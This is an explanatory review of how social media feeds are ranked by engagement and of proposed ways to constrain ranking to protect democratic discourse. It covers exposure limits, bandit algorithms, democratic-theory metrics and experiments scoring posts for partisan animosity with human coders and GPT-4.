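# Building constraints into recommender and search algorithms to protect democracy

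## How feeds are ranked, and what a constraint on ranking is

A recommender system is an algorithm that chooses and orders items for a user from a large pool. Social media feeds, news aggregators, video sites and music services all use one. Search engines also rank items, but in response to a query, and *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) points out that their results vary much less from one person to the next. Most adults in the United States regularly get news from social media (Cheng, Farzmahdi and colleagues, 2026, *Improving social media for democratic discourse*), so the order of a feed affects which political material many people see. Researchers and legislators have proposed that developers build limits into the ranking itself, so that it does not weaken democratic debate or treat some citizens worse than others. How such a limit could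 work depends on how the feed is ranked.

### From a pool of posts to an ordered feed

Early feeds did little ranking. Facebook and Twitter users in the 2000s subscribed to accounts and saw what those accounts posted. Resharing then let posts spread beyond the original poster's followers, and platforms have since moved towards feeds in which an algorithm picks posts it predicts will interest the user, whoever wrote them. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan describes this shift in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, and notes that no large platform uses only one of these designs. The order of posts matters even when users have chosen every account they see, because few people reach the end of their feed. Instagram reported that in 2016 its users saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds.

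X, formerly Twitter, is a convenient example because it publishes code for its main feed, "For You". When someone opens the feed, the system loads their recent likes, replies and reposts, and the list of accounts they follow. In the version that X (2026) updated in May, it then gathers candidate posts from followed accounts and from the rest of the platform, where a retrieval model selects likely matches. A filter removes ineligible posts. For each remaining post, a neural network estimates the probability that the user will take each of several actions. The system combines these estimates into a single score, sorts the posts by score and displays those at the top. ByteByteGo's *The Algorithm That Powers Your X (Twitter) Post* describes the same sequence from an engineer's perspective.

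The score is a weighted sum. Let p₁(i), p₂(i) and so on be the predicted probabilities that the user will like post i, reply to it, and so on through k actions, and let w₁, w₂ and so on be weights that the company sets. Then

score(i) = w₁p₁(i) + w₂p₂(i) + … + wₖpₖ(i)

The ranking depends heavily on the weights. X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026, *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*). At that ratio, a post with a 20% chance of a like and a 0.5% chance of a reply scores 0.20 + 27 × 0.005 = 0.335. A post with a 5% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a reply scores 0.05 + 27 × 0.02 = 0.59, so it ranks higher even though the user is only a quarter as likely to like it.

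Other platforms use different measures in the formula. According to Narayanan's Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Facebook combines likes, reactions, reshares and comments into a measure called "Meaningful Social Interactions", while YouTube ranks by expected watch time. YouTube ranked by click-through rate until 2012, but dropped it after clickbait thumbnails spread across the site.

All of these quantities measure engagement, which is recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and viewing time. Companies have wider aims, including revenue, loyal users and sometimes civic goals. Narayanan explains that they still rank by engagement because nobody has a good way to connect the choice of one post for one user to a result months later, whereas feedback on engagement arrives at once and for every post. Engagement is therefore a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place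 of what the companies care about. It also brings in advertising money, and Cheng and colleagues argue that this puts it inherently in tension with democratic discourse.

### What engagement ranking selects

The concern with this proxy is that people react most strongly to things they would not, on reflection, choose to see. A test of this has to account for whom a user follows, because a feed may be full of angry posts simply because its owner follows angry people.

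Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content*, avoided this problem by comparing two feeds for the same person. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States and used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that the ranking algorithm would have shown each of them. At the same time, they collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order. For each tweet, they reported what they thought the author was expressing, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

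The results are in standard deviations (SD), a unit of spread that allows comparison between studies. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 SD is a small effect and 0.5 SD a medium one. The tweets selected by the algorithm were more partisan (0.24 SD), more hostile to political opponents (0.24 SD) and angrier (0.47 SD) than the chronological ones. Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75 SD. After reading the algorithm's tweets, people felt worse about the other side (0.17 SD) and a little better about their own (0.08 SD). Overall, they wanted the algorithm's tweets very slightly more than the chronological ones (0.06 SD), but they wanted its political tweets less (0.18 SD).

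An obvious remedy would be to rank posts by what people say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by taking the twenty or so tweets that each person had rated and keeping the ten they most wanted. The new feed was less angry and less partisan, but nearly all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, and attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before. The researchers got better results by breaking ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of the one without hostility. This greatly reduced hostile content without giving readers more from their own side. The simulation had very few tweets to choose from, and the participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users generally, so the effects may differ in size on a whole platform.

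A newer audit, by Epstein and colleagues, looked at values instead of hostility. In September and October 2024, 715 American users of X, matched to national quotas for ethnicity, gender and party, let a browser extension collect their feeds. They also completed a survey based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and security. A language model labelled the values that each post expressed. The researchers could then compare each person's values with those expressed in posts from the accounts they follow, and with the values that make the algorithm more likely to promote one of those posts.

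On a scale from −1 to 1, people's values correlated at 0.30 with the posts of the accounts they followed and at −0.15 with the posts the algorithm amplified. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the figure for Republicans was slightly positive. Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies cause the mismatch. People mostly liked and reposted posts that fitted their values, but the posts they replied to fitted much less well, and for Democrats that correlation was slightly negative (−0.07). If people reply in order to argue, and the ranking gives replies a lot of weight, it will keep showing them posts they disagree with.

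That account is plausible, but the study did not test it causally, and its record of individual behaviour covers only 961 actions by 149 people. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) presents the finding as one about outrage, which the measurements do not support, since a post praising tradition is not hostile just because the reader cares little for tradition. Both audits also predate the code X released in January 2026, covered in PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026), so they describe earlier versions of the system.

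Other studies also find a gap between what people engage with and what they prefer on reflection. When participants in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) chose the values that their feeds should promote, the resulting ranking was uncorrelated with the ranking by engagement. The young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) clearly distinguished posts that attract engagement from posts that an ideal feed would put first.

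### The harms a constraint might target

A user who wants a different feed has a complaint about the service, but that alone does not justify a constraint meant to protect democracy. Such a constraint must be justified by a harm to others or to the public, and the proposals do not all address the same harm.

Hostility between political camps gets the most attention. Researchers usually measure it as affective polarization, the gap between people's warmth towards their own political side and towards the other side. Surveys use a feeling thermometer, on which people rate a group from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Someone who gives their own party 80 and the other party 25 has a gap of 55. Affective polarization differs from disagreement over policy, since two people can want the same tax rate and detest each other's party.

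Attacks on democratic norms are a separate target from hostility. A post that excuses political violence or urges officials to ignore an election result may be calm in tone, so a hostility filter would let it through.

One-sided information is harder to find by inspecting individual posts, because the problem is the mix, and every post in a lopsided feed may be accurate and polite. In *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) report partisan skews found through 323 audit experiments with "sock puppets", accounts that researchers control.

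Someone who examines a whole feed can still miss unequal treatment of citizens. Stray and colleagues give the example of job advertising, where a recommender may discriminate if its designers ignore how openings are distributed across legally protected groups. The political equivalent might be a group of speakers whose posts reach fewer people for no good reason. Detecting that requires comparing many users. So a harm may exist at the level of a post, a feed or a population, and the rule has to work at the same level.

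### A ceiling or a price

Suppose that a developer has picked a harm and can measure it. Write E for the engagement that a feed is expected to produce and H for the harm in it. A constraint is a condition that the ranking must meet whatever it costs in engagement:

maximise E, subject to H ≤ b

Here b is the ceiling. A penalty subtracts an amount for harm and leaves the ranking free to trade:

maximise E − λH

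λ (lambda) is the amount of engagement the developer will give up to avoid one more unit of harm. At λ = 0, the feed is an ordinary engagement feed. Twitter's 2023 formula already contained something like a penalty, though it was for annoying the user rather than for harming the public. As Narayanan observed in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, the formula gave a high weight to the predicted chance of negative feedback, such as a click on "not interested in this tweet".

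Take three posts, with λ = 0.5:

| Post | Engagement | Hostility | Engagement − 0.5 × hostility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.55 |

The order is A, B, C when posts are ranked by engagement alone, and the penalty changes it to B, C, A. Post A stays in the feed but moves to the bottom, which is what downranking means. The order depends on the penalty's weight, λ. Post A drops below B once λ passes 0.33 and below C once it passes 0.43, and the mild post C comes first when λ is above 1.

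A new post D, with engagement of 0.95 and hostility of 0.6, would score 0.65 and rank first, because under a penalty enough engagement can always outweigh the harm. By contrast, if the feed has room for two posts and a ceiling limits their average hostility to 0.3, B and C are the only pair allowed, and D is excluded however engaging it is.

The two methods are closely related. Engineers can enforce a ceiling by raising λ until H falls to b. This value of λ, called the Lagrange multiplier in optimisation, measures how much engagement they would gain by loosening the ceiling slightly. With few posts, the two methods can select different ones. If only A, B and C are available and the ceiling on average hostility is 0.45, the best permitted pair is A and C, but no value of λ would put both in the top two.

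The choice between a fixed penalty and a fixed ceiling matters most when the supply of posts changes. In a bitter election week there are more hostile posts like D, and a fixed penalty lets more of them through. A fixed ceiling keeps hostility at the same level, but the platform loses more engagement. The penalty is simpler to run because the system can score each post on its own. A ceiling applies to a collection of posts, so somebody has to decide whether that means one screen, one user's week or the average over the platform. They also have to decide how to count exposure, since a post in first place gets more attention than one in fortieth. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* discounts each post's contribution according to its position.

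Setting a penalty weight, λ, also gives poor control over how far a post will spread. In a simulation in Narayanan's Knight First Amendment Institute essay, demotion lowers the chance that users see a post in their feeds. Lowering that chance by 10% hardly changed the post's reach, but lowering it by 20% cut reach tenfold because the chain of resharing broke early. The exact figures come from a simplified model, but a developer who raises λ slightly may see almost no effect or may sharply cut a post's reach.

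### Rules on what people see and rules on what it does to them

In the example, H was the hostility of the posts on display. A rule on H is a rule on outputs. It might limit hostile posts to a twentieth of the political material on a user's first screen. A rule on outcomes would concern what people come to think or do, for instance that using the feed must not increase affective polarization. Most people ultimately care about outcomes, and the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to reduce risks to civic discourse and elections, is largely written in terms of outcomes.

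An output rule is much easier to build. The platform has a record of every post it displayed, and a classifier (a model that labels or scores posts) can rate each post before ranking. The classifier will make mistakes, but engineers can find them by checking its labels against human judgement.

It is hard to rank posts by their effect on outcomes such as users' attitudes, which is what made engagement attractive in the first place. Attitudes move over weeks or months, during which a user sees thousands of posts, reads other sites and talks to other people, so the data don't show which post caused a change. Surveys can measure attitudes, but few users answer them. A randomised experiment can compare the effects of two whole rankings, which helps in choosing between designs, but it doesn't produce a score for each post. Stray and colleagues list optimisation for long-term outcomes and causal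 inference about the effects of recommenders among the field's open problems.

People also learn to post what the ranking rewards and follow accounts it has shown them, so over time the algorithm partly shapes even a chronological feed. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison misses both effects. An experiment that changes the feeds of a few thousand users will not show what would happen if every poster on the platform had to adapt.

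An output rule assumes that people who see less hostility will feel less hostile. The evidence from Twitter gives that assumption some support, but only over a very short period, because participants reported their feelings right after each tweet. Milli and colleagues themselves point to a 2023 experiment by Andrew Guess and others that altered the ranking on Facebook and Instagram and found no significant change in affective polarization up to three months later.

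## Limiting how one-sided each person's feed may become

An exposure limit caps the share of a person's feed that can come from one political side. To apply it, a developer has to know which side each post comes from, but does not have to decide whether the post is true, fair or harmful.

### The case for a limit

Helberger (2019), in *On the Democratic Role of News Recommenders*, gives the media two roles in a democracy, which are to inform citizens well enough to vote and hold their representatives to account, and to provide a forum where people come across each other's ideas. A recommender that matches news to each reader may inform citizens better than a newspaper does but be much worse at providing that forum.

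The forum matters because voters choose a government together. People who have never heard the other side's reasons cannot weigh them, and may find an election defeat inexplicable. Voters also need to have heard of the same events before they can argue about them. Someone who buys a partisan newspaper also misses some of these reasons and events, but by choice. Helberger points out that readers of a personalised feed have less say in the selection and cannot easily see how it works.

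A limit on the share of a feed that comes from one side is also fairly easy to check, because an auditor who has labels for the sources can count the items from each. Unlike downranking individual political posts, it doesn't require judgments about each post that people will dispute.

It is less clear how often feeds become this one-sided. *Democratic Algorithms* (Poechhacker, 2024) reviews research with conflicting findings. One study of YouTube found that its recommendations had a strong polarising effect, while studies of Google and Facebook found little narrowing or attributed it mainly to users' own choices. A limit has no effect on feeds that are already mixed.

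### How learning narrows a feed, and a rule that stops it

In *An Algorithmic Framework to Control Bias in Bandit-based Personalization*, Celis, Kapoor and colleagues (2018) designed a limit that works while a system is still learning what a user likes. They had job adverts in mind as well as news, since an ad system may show well-paid jobs to some groups and not others.

They treat recommendation as a bandit problem, named after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. A gambler doesn't know which machine pays best, and learns only about the machines they play. Similarly, the system shows the user one of k articles and records a reward between 0 and 1, such as 1 for a click. The reward doesn't show whether the user would have clicked on a different article. The system therefore keeps a probability for each article, uses these probabilities to draw an article at random, and shifts them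 towards articles that get clicks. To fill a page, it repeats the draw.

Suppose a user clicks on 30% of the articles from side A and 10% of those from side B. Once the system has learned this, showing an article from side B instead of one from side A loses 0.2 expected clicks, so the system gets the most clicks by showing none from side B. The feed becomes entirely one-sided, although the user is only three times as likely to click on an article from side A. The same would happen if the user clicked on 25% of the articles from side B.

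The rule of Celis and colleagues stops this by putting a floor ℓ and a ceiling u on each group of articles:

ℓᵢ ≤ total probability of the articles in group i ≤ uᵢ

The limit must hold for every group of articles, every type of user and every draw, including the early ones. The system can still choose among the articles within a group, so two conservative readers can see different conservative articles.

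All the sets of probabilities that obey the rule make up the permitted set. If the ceiling is 75% for each of two sides, side A's share can lie anywhere from 25% to 75%. Expected clicks rise steadily with side A's share, so for the first user the best permitted feed takes 75% from side A:

0.75 × 0.30 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.25 clicks per article

Without the cap the figure is 0.30, so the cap reduces this user's clicks by a sixth. For the user who clicks on 30% and 25%, it reduces clicks by only about 4%. A platform would therefore lose few clicks from people with mild preferences, even though their feeds change just as much.

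With more than two groups, the permitted set is a polytope, a shape with flat faces and corners, and some corner always gives the highest expected reward. The system does not know at first which corner that is. Celis and colleagues measure what this ignorance costs as fair regret:

fair regret = T × (expected reward of the best permitted feed) − (reward received)

Here T is the number of articles shown. After 1,000 articles, the best permitted feed in the example would have received about 250 clicks, and a feed without limits could have received 300. A system that received 240 therefore has a fair regret of about 10. Low fair regret means that the system learns quickly within the limits, but it doesn't measure how many clicks are lost because of them.

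Their faster algorithm, Constrained-ε-Greedy, repeats four steps:

1. Take the average reward that each article has earned so far.
2. Find the permitted probabilities with the highest expected reward according to those averages. If no article belongs to two groups, this is simple: give each group its minimum, then add to the best articles until their groups reach the ceiling.
3. Draw an article from those probabilities, except in a small fraction ε of cases. In those cases, draw from a fixed fallback mix that lies well inside the limits and gives every article a chance.
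4. Record the reward, update the average and lower ε.

Both mixes obey the rule, so a blend of the two obeys it as well. Celis and colleagues prove that expected fair regret grows no faster, apart from a constant factor, than

log T / (margin × gap²)

The margin is the distance from the fallback mix to the nearest limit. The gap is the difference in expected reward between the best corner of the permitted set and the next best. In the example, the two corners earn 0.25 and 0.15, so the gap is 0.10. The bound grows logarithmically, so going from a thousand articles to a million only doubles it.

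This guarantee concerns the long run. Under the proof's schedule for ε, the system in the example would draw only from the fallback mix for the first 1,600 articles, and by then most news is stale. In their own tests, Celis and colleagues lowered ε much faster than the proof assumes. The model also assumes that users' tastes are fixed, so it cannot represent a reader whose interests change because of the feed.

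The evidence on lost revenue is preliminary. In one test, the researchers invented two groups of four articles and assumed that users would like the less favoured group less, by 0.1 on the reward scale. Guaranteeing that group a 25% share then reduced the reward by about 0.025 per article, which is just the assumed 0.1 multiplied by the share. The other test used the reading records of 21 people and sorted articles by subject, such as science or sport, but the rewards were again simulated. Celis and colleagues relate the lost revenue to the largest difference in any group's share between two users' feeds. Without limits, this difference can reach 100 percentage points, and lowering the maximum to 75 points reduced revenue by roughly 5%. In *Controlling Polarization in Personalization*, Celis, Kapoor and colleagues (2019) tested the method on more political material, using liberal and conservative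 news articles.

Some of the same researchers also built a working news search engine, described in *Balanced News Using Constrained Bandit-based Personalization* (Kapoor, Keswani and colleagues, 2018). It labelled articles as liberal or conservative using ratings from AllSides, an organisation that rates the political leaning of news sources. By default, each side got between 20% and 80% of the results, and users could move these limits with sliders. This kind of labelling is easy but crude, because if the label follows the outlet, a liberal newspaper's football report counts as liberal. Kapoor and colleagues leave open how to set the limits when users cannot or should not set them.

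### Who bears the cost

Fixed limits require someone to choose a number for each kind of content. In *Disincentivizing Polarization in Social Networks*, Borgs, Chayes and colleagues (2023) ask how a limit for fashion should compare with one for major world events, and why everyone should have to see a subject that interests nobody. They propose tying each user's exposure to what other users see instead.

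Borgs and colleagues show that the obvious rule, keeping every user's mix of content within a set distance of the average, works out badly for minorities. Suppose that 80 of 100 users like only side A, the other 20 like only side B, and nobody's mix may differ from the average by more than 20 percentage points. The average is already close to what the majority wants, so the platform loses the least engagement by changing the minority's feeds. The majority still see only side A, while the minority get feeds that are three quarters side A.

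Their preferred rule sets a minimum instead:

a user's share of a category ≥ γ × the average share of that category among all users

At γ (gamma) = 0 the platform can personalise without limit, and at γ = 1 everyone gets the same mix. A category that nobody watches has an average share of zero, so nobody has to see it. The table compares γ = 0.5 with the other rules for the same 100 users.

| Rule | Side B's share for the 80 who like A | Side A's share for the 20 who like B | Side B's share of all exposure |
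|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Within 20 points of the average | 0% | 75% | 5% |
| At least half the average share | 10% | 40% | 20% |
| At most 75% from one side | 25% | 25% | 35% |

The rule from Borgs and colleagues still shows each minority reader four times as much unwanted material as each majority reader. The two sides see the same total amount of it, however, because 80 × 10% equals 20 × 40%. Side B also keeps the 20% of all exposure it had without a limit. The fixed cap treats individual readers equally, but gives the smaller side's speakers far more exposure than they had before. A developer has to choose between treating readers equally and leaving speakers' exposure unchanged.

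Borgs and colleagues acknowledge that the minimum share does not distinguish a minority that deserves a hearing from a group of trolls or a hate group. If such a group's posts made up 2% of overall exposure, they would have to make up at least 1% of every user's feed.

Borgs and colleagues also study a penalty version, in which the platform pays in proportion to how far each user falls short of the minimum. They simulated it with the film ratings of 58 people. When the charge was low, the platform did best by paying some of it and continuing to personalise, but when the charge was high, it met the minimum. Users lost little satisfaction, but the test probably understates the loss. It estimated how much people liked a genre from the films they had watched, and people who dislike horror watch only the horror films they expect to enjoy, which would inflate the estimate. People may also mind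 films outside their favourite genre less than political content they disagree with.

The cap is also hard to enforce because an auditor sees only the posts that users received, not the probabilities behind them. A system that follows a 75% cap exactly can still fill the first four places in a feed with posts from one side about 32% of the time. Borgs and colleagues therefore suggest a version that applies to the posts actually shown over a whole period. An auditor could check this, but a reader who seldom scrolls past the fourth post might still see little from the other side. A limit that took each post's position into account would address this problem.

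### Which mix suits which idea of democracy

The right share depends on what citizens in a democracy are supposed to do, which this mathematics doesn't determine. Helberger compares three answers.

In the liberal model, citizens choose their representatives and are otherwise free to spend their attention as they like, even if they watch cat videos all year. They need enough information to vote and warning of a crisis, but they can get both outside the recommender. A narrow feed can even be useful if it helps someone become an expert others rely on. A liberal would therefore object to a compulsory exposure limit, since it overrides the reader's choice, but could welcome the sliders in the Balanced News search engine. Liberals also have reason to distrust a feed that narrows without the reader's knowledge, because the reader did not choose that either.

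In the participatory model, citizens take an active part in politics and need to know what the main groups in society want, so a recommender might suggest political news to someone who reads only about celebrities. In the deliberative model, citizens should also test their opinions against opposing ones and be willing to change their minds. Personalisation is useful here, because a system can use a reader's beliefs to pick out arguments the reader has not met. To do this, it has to record the reader's political opinions, which seriously reduces their privacy.

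In *Recommenders with a mission* (2020), Vrijenhoek, Möller, Helberger and colleagues turned these models into measurements. Calibration compares the topics and style of the recommended articles with those of the user's past reading. Fragmentation compares the news stories that different users receive, giving more weight to the top of each list. Activation measures how emotional the recommended articles are compared with all those available. Representation compares the balance of opinions in the feed with a target balance.

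| Model | Match to the user's usual topics | Stories shared between users | Emotional tone | Balance of opinions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | Close | Few | No target | No target |
| Participatory | Loose | Many | Moderate | As in society |
| Deliberative | No target | Many | Calm | Equal |

They add a critical model of democracy, which favours emotional writing and marginalised opinions. For this they use a fifth measure, alternative voices, which checks whether recommended articles mention people from minorities more or less often than the available articles do.

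The formula for representation makes the disagreement between the models exact. Let p(o) be the target share of opinion o and q(o) its share in the feed. Then

representation = sum over all opinions of p(o) × log( p(o) / q(o) )

A score of zero means that the feed matches the target. Suppose that 70% of the available articles support a policy and 30% oppose it, and a feed has the same proportions. Using natural logarithms, the feed scores 0 on the participatory target of 70/30, 0.09 on the deliberative target of 50/50, and 0.34 on the critical target, which reverses the shares to 30/70. A feed can score zero on only one of these targets at a time. A 75% cap prevents extremely one-sided feeds but doesn't correspond to any of the three targets. Supporters of the participatory and deliberative models could both accept it as a minimum.

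Vrijenhoek and colleagues acknowledge gaps in their measures. Software cannot yet reliably identify the opinions in an article, and the task is hard even for people, so the researchers suggest using the parties of the politicians mentioned in the article as a stand-in. A feed meant to reflect opinions "as in society" is compared only with the available articles, so it can omit an opinion that the press ignores and still get a perfect score. Only the fragmentation measure accounts for an article's position in the list. The alternative voices measure counts a hostile mention of a minority in the same way as an interview.

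### A broadcaster tries to build it

German law requires public broadcasters to offer a wide range of political, social and cultural information. Poechhacker, a sociologist, spent about a year from spring 2016 on a team at one of these broadcasters that was building a recommender for its video site. The team tried three ways to make the recommendations more diverse.

The team first considered adding noise by giving less weight to the system's prediction errors, so that its suggestions would stray from viewers' habits. The editors wanted variety with a thematic connection. One said that a crime series with "bunny" in its title should not lead to a documentary about rabbits. The developers feared that viewers would think the recommender was broken, and they dropped the idea.

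Next they built what they called an anti-recommender. It used the same model of viewers' tastes but picked the programmes furthest from what a person normally watched, and the test version of the site displayed them under the heading "something different". Nobody could say how these programmes were different, because the model had worked out its own unnamed dimensions from viewing patterns. The developer responsible asked Poechhacker, as the sociologist, what the dimensions meant, but he didn't know either.

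Finally, the team tried to measure diversity directly, as the average distance between the written descriptions of programmes. A soap opera scored very high, apparently because something different happens in every episode. The result amused the team, but they had no better formula. They could not derive one from the editors either, who judged programmes from experience and regarded the broadcaster's public mandate as self-evident.

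The failures arose mainly because the team had no definition of the range of views that the law was meant to protect, rather than because of problems with computing. Without a definition, the team measured the differences that the software could find. Labels for parties or opinions would have come closer to measuring that range, but somebody would have had to choose the categories and apply them to every programme.

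### Whether opposing views harden people

A different objection is that showing people opposing views may polarise them further. The best-known evidence comes from Christopher Bail and colleagues, who in 2017 paid a random selection of American Twitter users to follow an automated account for a month. Each day the account reposted 24 messages from politicians, commentators and organisations on the other side. Their 2018 paper, *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, reported that Republicans became substantially more conservative. Democrats became slightly more liberal, but that change could have been due to chance.

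Later experiments have mostly failed to find such a backlash. *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (2020), by Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock, found none in three large survey experiments. Ro'ee Levy's *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization* (2021) even found slightly less hostility to the other party among Facebook users who were offered news from its side, though their political opinions did not change.

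The closest test of an exposure limit is *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), by Brendan Nyhan and colleagues. During the 2020 American election campaign, they cut material from like-minded sources by about a third in the feeds of some 23,000 users for three months. This had no measurable effect on affective polarization or on how extreme people's opinions were. The result eases the worry that a limit would cause a backlash, but it also weakens the hope that a more balanced feed will make people like each other more. The stronger reason for a limit is that citizens should know what their opponents think, whether or not they come to like them more.

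The outcome may also depend on which opposing posts fill the quota. Celis and colleagues' algorithm chooses the ones the user is most likely to engage with. On X, replies have counted for far more than likes, and people often reply to posts that clash with their values, so the quota could fill with the posts that most provoke an argument. A limit on the share of each kind of post doesn't separate reasoned posts from insults, so a developer who wants reasoned ones has to assess the posts themselves.

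## Scoring posts for hostility and for approval across political divides

Researchers have proposed scoring individual posts for how strongly they encourage hostility towards political opponents and for how much they are valued by people who usually disagree with each other.

The argument for adding such scores is that feeds already promote values. If attacks on the other party attract comments, a formula that rewards comments promotes attacks, even if nobody intended it. Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023) argue in *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* that today's feeds therefore have a de facto position on democratic attitudes, which nobody has to state or defend. They want such values to be "explicit and tuneable", so that people outside the company can see what a feed promotes and argue about the weight it gets. Cheng and colleagues also want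 design to start from democratic values, including pluralism, free expression and equal participation.

### From a survey to a score

Platforms cannot record a post's effect on attitudes the way they record clicks. But social scientists have survey questions that measure people's attitudes towards democracy, and they have long written detailed instructions so that different people will code a text the same way. Jia and colleagues reasoned that instructions precise enough for a human coder would also work as a prompt for a large language model. They use the term "societal objective function" for a part of the ranking formula that comes from a social-science measure.

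Their eight-variable measure comes from a study of 32,059 people by Jan Voelkel and colleagues, which tested 25 ways to improve Americans' democratic attitudes. Researchers also call the measure AAPA, short for anti-democratic attitudes and partisan animosity.

| Variable | Meaning | Typical survey question |
|---|---|---|
| Partisan animosity | Dislike of the other party's supporters | How warm do you feel towards them? |
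| Support for undemocratic practices | Giving up democratic principles for party advantage | Should your party reject an election result if it loses? |
| Support for partisan violence | Willingness to use violence against the other side | Is violence justified if the other party wins more races? |
| Support for undemocratic candidates | Voting for your own side's candidate despite undemocratic conduct | Would you vote for someone who says the party should reject a defeat? |
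| Opposition to bipartisan cooperation | Resistance to working with the other party | Should the two parties' representatives work together? |
| Social distrust | Distrust of people in general | Can you trust most people? |
| Social distance | Avoiding personal contact with the other side | Would you be comfortable with close friends from the other party? |
| Biased evaluation of politicized facts | Doubting facts that suit the other side | Did the other party's president win office lawfully? |

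These questions describe people, but a ranking formula has to score posts, so two of the researchers wrote a codebook for rating posts. It rates a post from 1 to 3 on each of the eight variables, according to how strongly the post would promote that attitude in its audience. For partisan animosity, the coder looks for name-calling and for emotion or exaggeration. A post gets 1 if it has neither, 2 if it has one, and 3 if it has both. The eight ratings are added to give a total between 8 and 24.

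The two researchers coded 405 political Facebook posts from January 2023. Their ratings agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.895 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). They then turned the codebook into eight prompts for GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Each prompt contained the definition of one variable, the features to look for, the three-point scale and the post. GPT-4 returned a rating and a reason for it. The researchers refined the wording on 205 posts and tested the prompts on the other 200. GPT-4's total scores had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the human totals and differed from them by 1.2 points on average.

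Agreement varied by variable. Alpha was 0.81 for partisan animosity and 0.73 for partisan violence, but −0.09 for support for undemocratic practices, which is no better than chance. The human coders had given 99% of the test posts the lowest rating on that variable. GPT-4 matched them on only 72.5%, so it must have wrongly flagged more than 50 of the 200 posts. Jia and colleagues attribute the low agreement to the rarity of such posts, which made the prompt hard to calibrate.

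The wording of the prompt may also have contributed. Under it, a post that contains name-calling or emotional language is rated 2 for undemocratic practices, even if it supports no such practice. A rating of 3 requires support for the practice, name-calling and emotion together. An insult can therefore raise the score on more than one variable, while a calm call to ignore an election result fits none of the three ratings. In practice the total mostly measures hostility, and a developer who also wants to catch attacks on democratic norms would need a better prompt.

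### What the scores did to readers' feelings

In March 2023, Jia and colleagues recruited 1,380 Americans who supported or leaned towards one of the two main parties, and divided them at random into seven groups. Six groups each read 60 political posts on a mock social media site, and one group read nothing. Three of the feeds used the hand-coded scores:

- The downranking feed sorted posts by AAPA score, with the worst at the bottom.
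- The removal feed sorted posts by engagement but swapped the worst ones for pro-democratic posts.
- The warning feed kept the engagement order but blurred the worst posts until the reader clicked on them.

Of the other three feeds, one sorted posts by engagement, one sorted them by date, and one balanced liberal and conservative material. Participants then rated the other party on a feeling thermometer, which the researchers reversed so that 100 meant the most animosity. The table compares each group with the readers of the engagement feed.

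| Feed | Difference in animosity (points) | Effect size (SD) | Significant at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downranking | −5.0 | 0.25 | Yes |
| Removal | −4.5 | 0.20 | Yes |
| Warning | −3.2 | 0.18 | No |
| By date | −4.8 | 0.23 | Yes |
| Balanced | −1.0 | 0.06 | No |
| No feed | −8.1 | 0.40 | Yes |

Downranking and removal both reduced animosity a little. Sorting by date worked just as well without requiring any judgement about posts. People who read nothing felt the least animosity, so the better feeds may only have raised animosity less than the engagement feed did. The balanced feed made almost no difference, much like reducing like-minded sources on Facebook in 2020.

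The difference for downranking is 2.4 times its standard error, which is modest evidence in a study that compared 21 pairs of groups. A replication in June 2023 makes it more convincing. Jia and colleagues gave each of 558 new participants a feed that was ranked by engagement, downranked with the human scores or downranked with GPT-4's scores. Animosity averaged 74.8 after the engagement feed, 69.0 after the human-scored feed and 69.3 after the GPT-4 feed. Warmth towards the other party was thus about 25 degrees after the engagement feed and 31 after the GPT-4 feed, a difference of 0.25 SD. In both studies, the effect was similar for Democrats and Republicans but clearer among people with weak party ties.

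None of the feeds changed support for undemocratic practices, such as closing polling stations in areas that vote for the other party. Support was already low, at 16 on a scale from 0 to 100, and Voelkel's study had also found it harder to change than animosity. The experiment is therefore evidence that a feed can affect how people feel about their opponents, but not that it strengthens their commitment to democratic rules.

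The researchers measured engagement as time spent on the site and found no loss. Democrats were more satisfied with the downranking feed than with the engagement feed (0.25 SD), Republicans were equally satisfied with both, and people in both parties preferred the removal feed (about 0.35 SD). However, the participants had agreed to read 60 posts on a site they would never visit again, so the time they spent is weak evidence of whether users of a real platform would come back the next day.

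Participants also reported whether the site threatened users' freedom of expression. The warning feed raised much more concern than every other feed (by 0.57 to 0.77 SD), while downranking and removal raised no more than ranking by engagement. Jia and colleagues suspect that this reaction made the warnings less effective. Readers could see the warnings, but nothing in the downranking and removal feeds showed that the site had moved or replaced posts. People may object less to interventions they can't see, but that is a poor reason for a platform to prefer them.

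A real feed would also contain far less politics. Jia and colleagues' mock site showed only political posts, but according to studies they cite, political material makes up about 2% of posts on Facebook and 6% on Twitter. The downranking feed gave engagement no weight, which no commercial platform would do. Participants gave their thermometer ratings right after seeing the feed, so the ratings may have reflected a passing mood. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues have since tested an AAPA score in people's own feeds on X.

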